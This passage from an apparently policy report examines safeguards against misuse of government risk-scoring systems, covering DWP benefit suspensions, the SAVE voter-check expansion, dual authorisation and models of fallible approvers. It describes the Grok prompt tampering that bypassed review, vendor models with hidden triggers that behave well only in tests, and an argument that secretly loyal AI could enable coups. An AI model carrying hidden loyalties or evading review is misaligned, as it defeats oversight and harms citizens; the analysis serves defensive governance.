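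The same MP, Kate Osamor, described 29 affected constituents in a debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2022). Some had gone without payments for months, one of them for 11. People relied on food banks, fell into debt and faced eviction, and one woman lost her home. The department later restored and backdated several claims, and Osamor's office knew of none that the department had closed for fraud. One person waited seven months for more than £10,000 and received £200 in compensation. These cases show how much harm a wrong suspension can cause, even if the claimant eventually gets the money back. They cannot show how often suspensions were wrong, because people who have committed fraud probably seldom ask their MP for help.

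All 29 were Bulgarian nationals, and Osamor suspected discrimination. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects EU citizens' rights in the UK, later looked into similar concerns. According to the IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), it took no further action after DWP provided evidence, some of it classified, that nationality was not a risk factor in its advances model. The conclusion covers the advances model and does not explain why all of Osamor's cases involved Bulgarian nationals.

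Claimants also had few ways to correct a mistake. Stevens explains that if DWP refused to lift a suspension, the only legal challenge was judicial review, in which a court examines whether an official acted lawfully. One claimant was not told what evidence to provide until six weeks after her payments stopped. She sent it within days but was still unpaid six months later. Under official guidance, DWP was not supposed to suspend payments if this would cause hardship, but its letters in suspected fraud cases did not include an invitation to report hardship.

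Stevens asks whether DWP required a higher level of risk for a suspension than for a check. The case for doing so is strong. Suppose a check costs £25 in staff and claimant time, close to the £21.43 that DWP paid councils per housing review in 2020, and correcting a bad award saves £500. Checks are then worthwhile if more than 5% of flags are right, so the disability flags, of which 7.5% are right, just qualify. Suppose also that suspending payment immediately saves a further £300 when the flag is right, but costs the claimant £1,000 in arrears and borrowing when it is wrong. Suspension is then worthwhile only if more than 77% of flags are right, well above even the 47% for housing flags.

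Big Issue's *DWP should never use AI to suspend benefit claims, experts insist* reports that a senior official told MPs in January 2024 that DWP had stopped suspending all the flagged cases after feedback from claimants and politicians. The department maintained that staff had always made the final decision on fraud. In an answer later that month, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2024), a minister said payments would continue if claimants supplied all the evidence on time, but staff could still suspend them where the risk of fraud or error was high.

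An approver could catch this mistake in advance by comparing the share of flags that are correct in the new group with the share needed to justify a suspension. This comparison requires a realistic estimate of the harm to claimants, which the programme office is unlikely to have unless it asks people who have been through a suspension.

### No legal basis

A new use can be unlawful even if the model is accurate. In 2017, DWP made it easier for social landlords to request direct rent payments and deductions from the benefits of tenants in arrears, aiming to prevent evictions and protect landlords' finances. A computer program automatically approved the deduction requests. A court later ruled the program unlawful, according to News Sniffer's *DWP program that automatically approves landlord benefit deduction requests ruled unlawful*. The objection was that claimants could not put their case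 before the money went to their landlords.

Even a genuine error may not give officials the legal power to act on it. CPAG's *DWP's Targeted Case Review* points out that officials may revise a benefit decision only on a ground set out in law, so correcting every mistake retrospectively could be unlawful. Australia's Robodebt scheme also lacked a valid legal basis. For proposal (b), the evidence to ask for is a written legal opinion that identifies the power to suspend payment on a score alone and what the claimant must be told first. A lawyer asked only a general question about "using the model to reduce fraud" may not consider either point.

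### Feedback

Once a system is in use, its decisions shape the data that its builders use to test and retrain it. Suppose two districts each have 10,000 claims, 500 of them with errors. The model rates northern claims as riskier, so staff check 2,000 claims in the north and 500 in the south. If they find errors in 5% of the claims they check, they record 100 in the north and 25 in the south. Builders who treat every unchecked claim as correct will conclude that northern claims are four times as risky. With the next version, staff check even more claims in the north, although both districts have the same error rate.

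When an agency suspends payments to people the model flags, some honest claimants will give up, and the agency will close their claims. If it records each closure as an error caught, the model will appear more accurate than it is, and later versions trained on these records will learn to flag similar people.

Feedback from the system's decisions can affect the data only once the system is in use, so reviewers cannot observe it before approval. They can still ask whether the agency will keep checking some claims at random, regardless of score. DWP does this with its advances model, which gives it a control group that the model did not select. In its analysis for 2024–25, DWP found that the model referred some age groups more often than the reference group of 35-to-44-year-olds, although those referrals were less likely to be correct. DWP decided to retrain the model.

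Some models also lose accuracy gradually. *Dynamic Prediction of Reoffending in Individuals Given Community Sentences* reports that predictions of reoffending become increasingly inaccurate if they ignore how long a person has gone without offending. A test on the day of sentencing would not reveal this. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* says that even a locally validated tool can become unreliable when the population or police practice changes, and recommends periodic audits, preferably by independent bodies. For the disability model, auditors would need a new random sample of claims each time, because the original sample might no longer reflect current claimants and error rates.

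## Misuse of a change of scope, and what can stop it

People who misuse a system may control some of the approvers whose job is to stop them. The four actors below differ mainly in how many approvers they control.

| Who misuses the system | What multi-party approval can stop | What only an outside body can stop |
|---|---|---|
| A lone insider | Changes that must pass through a second person | Changes by an administrator who can switch off the approval rule, or by two people in league |
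| A vendor | Changes that the agency itself must install or pay for | Changes on the vendor's own servers, and hidden behaviour in the model |
| An office extending its powers | Uses that need another body's records or consent | Uses that the office can start alone or with a willing partner |
| A leadership that commands every approver | Very little, though refusals cause delay and publicity | Nearly everything else |

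### A lone insider

Suppose an analyst in the hypothetical agency can edit the housing model's settings file. The analyst adds a line that raises the score of every claim from one district. The next morning the software runs normally, and staff start asking hundreds of people for bank statements because of where they live.

The standard defences come from computer security. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) catalogues the safeguards that US federal agencies use to protect their systems. One of them, separation of duties, divides a sensitive job so that nobody can abuse it alone. For example, the staff who manage access to a system should not also manage its audit functions. In the hypothetical agency, the analyst who writes the settings could not also release them, and neither the analyst nor the person who releases them could edit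 the log.

A hurried office can ignore a division of jobs that exists only on paper. Dual authorization builds the rule into the software. Under the version for system changes, nobody can alter the chosen components unless two qualified people approve and implement the change. Each agency decides which components need this protection. For the housing model, it could work as follows:

1. The analyst submits a new settings file but cannot write to the live system.
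2. The software computes a digital fingerprint of the file and shows a second person every changed line.
3. The second person approves the file from a separate account. The software rejects any approval from the analyst's own account.
4. The release program installs the file only if its fingerprint matches the approved one, so the analyst cannot swap the file afterwards.
5. A log that neither person can edit records both names.

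NIST expects both people to have the expertise to judge whether the change correctly carries out what the organisation approved. A second person who can't read the settings file would add little. Even an expert checks only that the file matches the decision, which doesn't help if the decision itself was corrupt.

Two people can also collude, and NIST suggests rotating the duty to make this harder. Suppose one in 100 eligible employees would knowingly approve a corrupt change. If the software picks the second person at random, the analyst has a 1% chance of getting a willing partner. If the analyst can choose among 20 colleagues, the chance that at least one is willing rises to about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰), though the analyst would still have to find that colleague without alerting the others. Agencies that add approvers for convenience should therefore let the software choose who approves each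 change.

An incident at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows what can happen when someone can bypass a review process. The company's chatbot, Grok, answers posts on the social network X by following a prompt, a set of standing instructions. On 14 May 2025, it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide* quotes the company's statement that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI's admission that the existing review process for prompt changes had been bypassed.

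Grok is a public chatbot rather than a government adviser, but the housing model has the same weakness, because a few lines in its settings file can redirect the whole system. A review process that people can bypass will stop only those who choose to follow it. If dual authorization had been in place, a lone employee's attempt should have failed at release.

xAI promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It also said it would publish its prompts and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*. Publication lets outsiders spot a strange instruction, as long as the published prompt is the one in use. The company had blamed an earlier incident, in February 2025, on a former OpenAI employee's change to the prompt. In July, after further antisemitic output from Grok, members of Congress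 asked which of the promised checks xAI had actually enacted, in a letter published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025).

The evidence that this was unauthorised tampering comes from xAI. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company did not say what happened to the staff involved. One employee may have acted alone, or someone senior may have asked for the change, and a company would have reason to prefer the first account. Only someone outside xAI with the right to see its access logs could establish which happened.

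### A vendor

A government that rents a model running on the vendor's servers is in much the same position as Grok's users. The vendor can change the prompt or the model overnight, and the agency's approvers will not see a proposal. If the agency runs the model on its own machines, its approvers can at least refuse to install a new version.

A vendor also has motives that its customers do not share. If the agency pays it for each overpayment found, it gains by making the housing model flag more people. It might also keep claimants' records to train a product for private landlords. The agency's approvers control the contract, the data they send and the functions they switch on. They can insist on a clause requiring their consent to any change, but they need an auditor with a right to inspect the vendor's systems to check that it complies.

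*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by GAO, the audit office of Congress, explains that a 2025 White House memorandum on buying AI requires US agencies to have policies that ensure compliance with privacy rules, both when an agency buys a system that handles personal information and when a contractor uses one. GAO found that the wider White House guidance on AI fully addressed only two of ten privacy challenges that experts had identified. An official negotiating with a vendor may therefore not know which privacy protections to ask for.

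Hidden behaviour is the hardest vendor problem. A developer could train a model to score claims fairly in tests and differently when some trigger appears in live data. Five approvers who all read the same clean test report would give no more protection than one. An outside examiner with access to the model and its training data would have a better chance of finding the trigger, though even a thorough examination might miss it.

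### An office that wants wider powers

An office that extends its own powers often does so openly, because it sincerely believes its mission justifies it. A fraud team that wants tax records to check housing claims will find plenty of support within its own department, where everyone answers for the same savings target, so the approval that matters is from the body that holds the tax records.

The US Congress gave that body a formal role in 1988 by amending the Privacy Act with the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act. The 1988 Act regulates computer comparisons between sets of records, mainly those used to check people's eligibility for federal benefits or to recover money from them. District judge Sooknanan (2026), in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*, summarises the Act's central rule that an agency may not disclose records for a matching programme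 to another federal agency, or to a state or local government, without a written agreement.

The agreement must set out the programme's purpose and legal authority, the records it will use and the results the agencies expect, including any savings. It must also give GAO access to the records needed to check compliance. A Data Integrity Board in each federal agency involved then approves or rejects the agreement, normally after reviewing a cost-benefit analysis. Each board consists of senior officials, including the one responsible for privacy and the agency's internal watchdog, the inspector general, who may not chair it. The public and Congress must receive notice before the matching starts.

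An agreement lasts no more than 18 months. The board can renew it for up to a year without a fresh review, but only if the programme will continue unchanged and each party certifies that it has complied. This is a good defence against function creep because a matching programme, unlike most permissions, ends unless an official renews it and states that nothing has changed.

The Act also generally requires an agency to verify the information from a match independently, notify the person and allow time for a reply before it stops a benefit. Proposal (b), automatic suspension, would break this rule if the hypothetical agency were American and its flags came from such a match.

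The safeguards are weaker against pressure from higher up. The agency head appoints the board, and if the board rejects an agreement, a party to it can appeal to the director of OMB, who serves the president. The Act's definition of matching also leaves gaps. For instance, comparing voter lists with citizenship records is neither a check on a benefit claim nor an attempt to recover money, so it is doubtful whether the Act covers it.

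### How SAVE came to check whole voter rolls

That doubt matters for the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements service (SAVE). The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs it to confirm people's citizenship or immigration status for agencies that grant benefits and licences. SAVE looks up records and makes no predictions, but it counts as an advisory system here because other officials act on its answers.

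Sauer (2026), the government's chief advocate before the Supreme Court, notes in *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* that states had used SAVE to check voters since 2005. Until 2025, however, they could check only one person at a time. They also needed a DHS number, such as an alien registration number, which most people born in the United States do not have.

The 2025 overhaul removed these limits. SAVE gained access to the master file of the Social Security Administration (SSA), so officials could search by Social Security number. The system now covered citizens by birth, and states could upload lists of voters in bulk. This changed both the people and the data in scope. The decision stayed nominally the same, although checking an entire electoral roll is very different from checking one doubtful registration.

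According to Sooknanan, President Trump signed an executive order on 25 March 2025 directing DHS to give state and local officials free access to systems for verifying voters' citizenship, and directing SSA to make its databases available to election officials. DHS and SSA signed a letter agreement on 15 May, and the expanded service opened a week later. The change formally met the definition of multi-party approval because two agencies with separate responsibilities had agreed to it, but both agencies answered to the president who had ordered it.

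The Privacy Act requires an agency to publish a notice when it revises a system of records, and to announce any new use at least 30 days ahead and invite comments. DHS published its notice on 31 October, more than five months after the launch, and declared the modified system effective on publication. SSA published its notice on 12 November. DHS's new assessment of the privacy effects is also dated 31 October, according to the references in CLC, Center for Media and Democracy, Common Cause and Protect Democracy's *Amicus Brief* (2026).

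In internal analyses from July and September 2025, DHS privacy staff recorded that the change did not comply with the Privacy Act and warned that inaccurate SSA data could produce false results. DHS kept the system running. The privacy staff could record an objection but evidently could not halt the change, much like the hypothetical agency's lawyer, whose advice the approving official may ignore.

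Immigrants can get a Social Security number before they become citizens, and they need not tell SSA when they naturalise. SSA acknowledged that its citizenship information was accurate for its own programmes but might be out of date for other purposes. In Texas, naturalised citizens received letters giving them 30 days to prove their citizenship, and some lost their registrations. The Washington Times (2026) reports evidence from Travis County that a quarter of the voters SAVE had flagged there had already proved their citizenship, so at least that share of the flags was wrong.

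The government's main justification is a 1996 law that requires DHS to answer when a state asks about a person's citizenship. Sauer argues that DHS could rarely do so through the old SAVE, because states often lacked the number it required. Five states had sued over this before the overhaul. The new version handled more than a million requests a day. Sauer also reads the law as overriding other statutes' restrictions on sharing citizenship information. On this account, SAVE reports only that it can't confirm someone's citizenship, in some cases after a manual review, and never declares that the person is not a citizen. The state then decides what to do.

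That last point is correct about who makes the decision, but a state official who receives "cannot confirm" for a registered voter will treat that person differently than if no search had taken place. DHS's model agreement at least tells states to ask the voter for proof, which protects people who open the letter in time and have their documents available.

The State of Texas, which joined the case to defend SAVE, argued in its *Motion to Dismiss Amended Complaint* (2026) that the move to bulk searches was merely an improvement in customer service, which a court could not review. This is a legal version of the argument that the change was only maintenance. Texas also argued that the later comment period had cured any failure to give notice, and cited another judge's ruling that a similar claim was moot.

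The courts have gone back and forth:

- In November 2025 Sooknanan declined to halt the system early, because the plaintiffs had not shown irreparable harm.
- On 22 June 2026 she set aside the modified system and both notices. She found that the agencies had unlawfully disclosed Social Security records, used data for a purpose incompatible with its collection, and given notice too late. She left the claims under the Computer Matching Act undecided.
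- In July she refused to suspend that ruling during the appeal. Sooknanan (2026), in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, reasoned that notice after launch would empty the words "prior to" of meaning.
- DHS disabled the new functions, but a Florida court ordered it to restore some of them for four states. DHS had promised those states these functions in a settlement in November 2025.
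- On 4 September the federal appeals court in Washington also refused to suspend her ruling, by two votes to one, and ordered a faster appeal, according to Democracy Docket's *In latest win for voters, appeals court rejects bid*. The dissenting judge, Gregory Katsas, thought the system was probably lawful.
- On 25 September the Supreme Court allowed the government to use the overhauled system, as NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) reports.

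SAVE can therefore operate in its expanded form while the appeal continues. The Supreme Court's order does not finally decide whether the expansion was lawful, and so whether it counts as misuse. Sooknanan concluded that the government had "knowingly trampled on the privacy rights of American citizens", but the government maintains that Congress authorised the searches. *Judge blocks use of federal database to check citizenship* (Swenson and Hussein, 2026) reports that DHS's general counsel dismissed the ruling as the work of the political left. The late notice seems harder to defend than the searches themselves, since the statute requires notice first, although Katsas expected that part of the ruling to fail on appeal too.

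Whatever the final answer, the outside check came late, in a June ruling 13 months after the launch. *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reports that several states had by then run their entire voter lists through SAVE. The plaintiffs' early request had failed because they could not yet show enough harm, and by the time they could, people had lost their registrations. A duty to give 30 days' advance notice is supposed to prevent this, but it depends on the agency to start the process.

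### A leadership that commands every approver

A president or minister who wants a change can order several agencies to agree to it, as the SAVE case shows. Officials can still refuse, resign or tell the press. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought, argue that advanced AI could remove even that obstacle. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

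1. Taking power unlawfully has always required the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers, police and civil servants.
2. Because those people can refuse, a leader whose plans most of them reject will probably fail.
3. AI systems more capable than humans could do the work of many of these people.
4. A small group could control those systems. Leaders could replace staff with AI that is loyal to them, developers could build in secret loyalties that survive testing, or a few insiders could keep the most powerful capabilities to themselves.
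5. A few people could therefore take power without the cooperation of many, even in an established democracy.

The argument concerns AI far more powerful than a system that ranks benefit claims, but a small version of the third premise already applies to advisory systems. If every suspension needs a caseworker's signature, a minister who wants to stop payments in a hostile district needs hundreds of caseworkers to sign. Under proposal (b), the minister needs only the cooperation of the few people who control the cut-off.

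The second premise may overstate how much the need for human cooperation restrains leaders. Officials obey dubious orders fairly often, and the SAVE overhaul went ahead without AI replacing anyone. If refusals seldom stop leaders now, automation removes less of a check than the argument implies. The best reply is that refusals matter most in extreme cases, such as an order to fire on a crowd, which are the cases the paper is about.

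The third premise depends on timing. People still have to guard the data centres, repair the machines and do other physical work, and they can refuse as long as a leader needs them. Gradual replacement would also give legislatures and courts time to notice, if they could see what was happening inside the agencies.

Control over AI might also be less concentrated than the fourth premise requires. If several companies and governments have comparable systems, a leader's opponents will have them too. An AI trained to decline unlawful orders could also be a firmer check than an official who depends on a salary. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept much of this. They recommend rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, access for several parties, and purchases from several independent suppliers. But whoever can rewrite the AI's instructions can remove its refusals, so changes to those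 instructions need approval from people the leadership does not command. The argument shows that a seizure of power is a serious possibility, but not how likely it is. The case for acting on it rests on how hard such a seizure would be to reverse.

Several approvers may not act as separate checks if one person can dismiss them all. Suppose a change needs five approvals, and each official has an independent 30% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses and blocks the change is 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). But if the minister can dismiss anyone who refuses and appoint someone with the same 30% chance of refusing, the change will eventually pass, after about two dismissals on average (5 × 0.3/0.7 ≈ 2.1). In practice it would probably take fewer, because the minister would choose loyal replacements and the remaining officials would have seen their colleagues dismissed.

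Requiring the cooperation of several officials can still be worthwhile when a leader can replace those who refuse. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy left office rather than carry out the order, and the next official in line obeyed it. The refusals didn't save the prosecutor, but through them the whole country learned what was happening, and Nixon resigned the following August. The requirement would have achieved much less if the two officials had left quietly.

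Requiring several approvers therefore protects better against some problems than others if one person can dismiss them all. They can still catch an honest mistake because they bring different knowledge, and they can judge independently when the request comes from a fraud team or a lone analyst with no power over their jobs. When it comes from the person who can dismiss them, they act more like a single approver, though the process still adds a delay. A leader who can waive the approval rule doesn't need to dismiss anyone. Some officials at Homeland Security have this waiver power over AI safeguards.

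An approval requirement can stop leaders from misusing a change of scope only if at least one approver can refuse without losing their job. A judge who decides on a surveillance warrant can do so, as can an official with a fixed term whom only the legislature can remove. If the same minister appoints the head of the hypothetical agency's disability-benefit office and the official who approves proposal (b), requiring both to sign protects claimants from overeager managers but not from the minister.

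## Requiring several approvers: what it catches and what it costs

Approvers who cannot stop a determined minister may still catch an honest manager's mistake. How often they catch one depends on how many must agree and whether they tend to make the same mistakes. Extra approvers also refuse some beneficial changes, so an agency needs a rough idea of how that loss compares with the benefit of catching mistakes.

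### A model of fallible approvers

Sah and Stiglitz's *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986) studies organisations whose members sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. When two members must both approve a project, the organisation accepts fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones than when either can approve it alone. Their *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) covers committees of any size, in which a project goes ahead if at least k of the n members accept it. The members want the same outcome and differ only in their judgment. Each examines the project and votes yes or no, because sharing everything they know would take too much effort.

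Suppose officials at the hypothetical agency propose 100 scope changes, 20 of them harmful and 80 sound. Each approver passes a harmful proposal with probability 0.3 and rejects a sound one with probability 0.1, and the approvers' mistakes are independent. If three approvers must all agree, a harmful proposal passes with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. If at least two of the three must agree, the probability is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216.

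| Rule | Harmful proposals passed (of 20) | Sound proposals blocked (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Any one of three | 13.1 | 0.1 |
| Two of three | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| All three | 0.5 | 21.7 |

Requiring two of three approvers stops more harmful proposals and blocks fewer sound ones than relying on a single approver. Requiring all three stops about four more harmful proposals than requiring two, but it also blocks about 19 more sound ones. Unanimity is therefore worthwhile only if passing a harmful proposal does more than about five times as much harm as blocking a sound one.

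In Sah and Stiglitz's model, an organisation should require all n members to agree when

L / G ≥ ((1 − g) / (1 − b)) × (g / b)ⁿ⁻¹

where g and b are the chances that one member passes a good project and a bad one. L is the loss from a bad project multiplied by the share of projects that are bad, and G is the gain from a good project multiplied by the share that are good. In the example, the right-hand side is (0.1 / 0.7) × 3² ≈ 1.29. Sound proposals are four times as common as harmful ones, so each harmful one must cost at least 4 × 1.29 ≈ 5.1 times as much. The formula also means that an agency should require wider agreement when the proposals it receives get worse.

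In theory, adding approvers could eliminate mistakes. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) argues that enough fallible people, suitably arranged, can make perfect decisions if their judgments are better than random, and that only the cost prevents it. This depends heavily on the assumption that their mistakes are unrelated.

### Shared error

A shared error is a mistake that several approvers make because they rely on the same information, assumptions or superior. Suppose the programme office tests its model on disability claims but only assumes its error rate for housing claims. The lawyer, the privacy officer and the approving official all read the test report and wrongly conclude that about half of the flags will be right.

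Now suppose that all three approvers make the same mistake on 20% of harmful proposals, while each one's overall chance of passing a harmful proposal stays at 0.3. The shared mistake accounts for 0.2 of that. The other 0.1 comes from separate mistakes on the remaining 80% of harmful proposals, so each approver's chance of error on those is 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125. If all three must approve, the probability that a harmful proposal passes is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ ≈ 0.202. They therefore pass 4.0 of the 20 harmful proposals, compared with 0.5 when all their mistakes were independent.

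Adding more approvers would barely help. Ten approvers who all had to agree would still pass 4.0 harmful proposals and would block 52 of the 80 sound ones. Reducing the mistakes that approvers share from 20% of harmful proposals to 10% would help much more, since three approvers would then pass only 2.2.

Shared error also weakens the case for unanimity over a majority. With the same 20% overlap, a two-of-three rule passes 4.7 harmful proposals, and unanimity stops only 0.7 more. If mistakes about sound proposals remain separate, unanimity still blocks 19 more sound proposals than the majority rule does. To justify unanimity, a harmful proposal would have to do about 30 times as much harm as blocking a sound one. That is plausible for automatic suspension, which could leave thousands of people without rent money, but less so for a change to the order in which staff check documents.

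### Choosing approvers who differ

An agency can make shared error less likely by choosing approvers who have different information, consider different questions and report to different superiors. For proposal (a), the extension to disability benefit, the head of the disability-benefit office could have staff check a random sample of claims by hand, which would give one approver a figure that did not come from the programme office. The SAVE case illustrates why separate superiors matter, since both agencies that agreed to the change answered to the president who had ordered it.

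Approvers who ask different questions can work well together even if each is a poor judge of proposals in general. Suppose a third of the harmful proposals have a legal flaw, a third have a statistical flaw, and a third would hurt claimants in a way that only front-line staff would foresee. Each field has one specialist, who passes 10% of the harmful proposals in that field and 70% of the other harmful proposals. On average, each specialist passes half of all harmful proposals, compared with 30% for the approvers in the earlier example. But if all three must agree, a harmful proposal gets through with probability 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049.

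| Approvers | Harmful proposals passed if all three must agree | If two of three are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Similar, with separate mistakes | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Similar, with the same mistake on 20% | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Three specialists | 1.0 | 10.6 |

A majority rule is a bad choice when approvers have different specialties, because two who don't understand a flaw can outvote the one who does. If a lawyer finds that the agency has no power to suspend payments on a score alone, a statistician's approval doesn't give it that power. Majority voting makes more sense when several people judge the same question, such as whether a trial was large enough.

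### Approving despite doubts

The model assumes that approvers vote according to their private judgment. Sah and Stiglitz set aside the possibility that a member approves regardless of the evidence, but *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows why a rational juror might vote to convict regardless of the evidence when conviction requires a unanimous vote.

The same reasoning applies to the three similar approvers in the first example. If one of them doubts a proposal, the chance that it is sound is 8/22, or 36%, because an approver would doubt 8 of the 80 sound proposals and 14 of the 20 harmful ones. But under unanimity, a refusal affects the outcome only if the other two approve. Among the proposals that two approve and the third doubts, about 6.5 are sound and 1.3 are harmful, which raises the chance to 84%. The doubter may reasonably decide to trust the others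 and sign. If all three reason this way, each may sign despite having doubts, so their signatures are weak evidence that the proposal is sound.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer find that a unanimity rule can lead to many wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and that a larger jury may even be more likely to convict an innocent person.

This objection has less force when a mistake would be very harmful. In the example, signing despite the doubt makes sense only if making a harmful change is less than about five times as bad as losing a sound one (6.48 / 1.26 ≈ 5.1). This is the same threshold as before, so these approvers have a reason to suppress their doubts only where a majority rule would have been better anyway. An approver who suspects that the others relied on the same flawed report should also give the others' signatures less weight.

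Laboratory evidence supports the theory's account of how individuals vote better than its prediction about outcomes. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), groups of three or six people made jury-like decisions, with conviction requiring either a majority or a unanimous vote, and with or without deliberation beforehand. Under unanimity, many participants voted to convict even though their private information pointed to innocence. The groups still wrongly convicted less often than under majority rule. That result is reassuring for an agency mainly worried about approving harmful changes.

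Conversation may also help. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* disputes the case against unanimity. *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) summarises his results: unanimous juries can use their information fully if they talk before voting and have very similar preferences. Approvers in an agency can talk too, but one person's wrong assumption could spread to the rest, so it seems better for each to write down a judgment before they meet.

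Bouton and colleagues propose giving each member three options: consent, dissent or veto. A reform passes if enough members consent and nobody vetoes it. In their simplest example, three people each have a piece of evidence that is right two-thirds of the time. Under plain unanimity, a person with negative evidence must either block the reform alone or hide the doubt, and the group's decision matches its combined evidence only about 88% of the time. Letting members dissent without blocking raises this to 100%.

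An agency could adapt this by letting each specialist veto a proposal only on their own question and requiring two consents to pass it. The lawyer could then block a suspension that had no legal basis, but their doubts about the size of the trial would count only as a vote against. In the specialist example, this rule would pass 1.8 harmful proposals rather than 1.0, but block fewer sound ones. Bouton and colleagues assume that some members always prefer the status quo, and under either rule such a member could veto every proposal.

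### When extra approvers make less effort

People may also work less carefully when they know that somebody else will check. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could increase the risks they were meant to reduce. He gave three reasons:

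- Common-mode error: an added element can cause the whole system to fail, as when one of the new guards is working with the attackers.
- Social shirking: each guard relies on the others to stay alert.
- Overcompensation: people who feel safer take bigger risks.

All three have counterparts among approvers. For example, a lawyer may skim the test results because a statistician will read them, while the statistician assumes the lawyer would have noticed anything alarming.

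Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan, examines the arithmetic behind the shirking argument. In Sagan's illustration, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards together are then 84% effective, five are only 56% effective, and six are useless. Bunn changes one assumption, so that each new guard lowers the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level instead of 15 points. Five guards are then about 92% effective together, and adding more reduces that figure only slowly.

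The results in the approver example are just as sensitive to this assumption. One approver working alone catches 70% of harmful proposals. If each added colleague lowers every approver's catch rate by 15 percentage points, three approvers who must all agree pass 4.3 of the 20 harmful proposals, rather than the 0.5 they would pass if their rates stayed at 70%. Four approvers pass 6.3, slightly more than the 6 that one approver working alone would pass. If each added colleague instead lowers the catch rate by 15% of its current value, three approvers pass only 2.4.

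Bunn notes that there was no public data on how strong these effects were. Adding people can also make each person try harder. Guards at some nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might have persuaded them to stay. Likewise, an official who would not dare to refuse a powerful programme office alone might refuse alongside two others. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, later simulated a generic security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, but a simulation built on Sagan's hypotheses cannot show how strongly those mechanisms operate in practice.

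To find out, Bunn recommends collecting data from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage. People outside the guard force should design the exercises, since guards are unlikely to take seriously the idea that they shirk. An agency could run a similar test by occasionally inserting a flawed proposal, such as one whose test report uses the wrong error rate. If three approvers together catch hardly more of these than one does, they are probably relying on each other or making the same mistakes. The test would work only if approvers believed that a planted proposal might be real, since otherwise they would be unusually careful.

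### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have much more experience with second checks. Many require two nurses to verify a medicine before giving it to a child. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, studied whether this prevents mistakes. They directly observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 young patients and compared the errors under different kinds of checking.

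Nurses almost always double-checked when required to, but the second nurse rarely worked out the answer independently. Usually the check was "primed", meaning that one nurse shared information with the other. Primed double-checks were no better than a single nurse's check at reducing the number or severity of errors. Each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or about 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

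A second approver who receives a finished proposal, with its conclusion stated and a colleague's signature already on it, is in much the same position as the second nurse. Agencies could withhold earlier approvers' opinions and ask each new approver to recalculate the important figures. For proposal (a), that might mean calculating the share of flags that were correct from the raw trial results before reading the programme office's estimate.

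In one encouraging result, Westbrook and colleagues found that errors were less common and less serious when nurses double-checked a dose without being required to. Perhaps people check more carefully when they have decided that a check is worthwhile. But the nurses who chose to check may have had more time or been more careful in general, so the checks themselves may not explain the difference.

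Later studies are mixed and also mostly observational:

- *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, an audit of public and private hospitals, linked double-checking to lower odds that an error would be harmful.
- *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* associated double-checking with a 30% lower risk of missed doses. It also cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to say whether double-checking beats single-checking. Most of the comparisons in that review did not establish whether the checks were truly independent.
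- *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, compared units that double-checked the preparation of every drug with those that checked only high-risk ones. The selective units had six times the odds of reporting five or more errors a year. Units with no double-check at all did not differ clearly from those that checked everything, which makes it hard to credit the checks. Units that look harder for errors may also report more of them.

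Poor execution is a likely reason for the mixed results. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation exercise for hospital staff, participants performed a median of only one of the seven steps in a proper double-check. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, lists interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and the belief that a check is unnecessary among the main obstacles. It also notes that a record of a completed check does not show that the check was independent, which is surely also true of a signature on an approval form.

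Approvers of a scope change see far fewer cases than the nurses who checked doses, and have days or weeks for each, so fatigue and interruptions should matter less. But approvers have to judge whether a trial supports a claim, while the nurses were mostly verifying plain facts such as a name or a volume. The hospital evidence is therefore more useful for showing how a check can become a formality than for predicting how many bad proposals a panel would catch.

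### Two people watching one system

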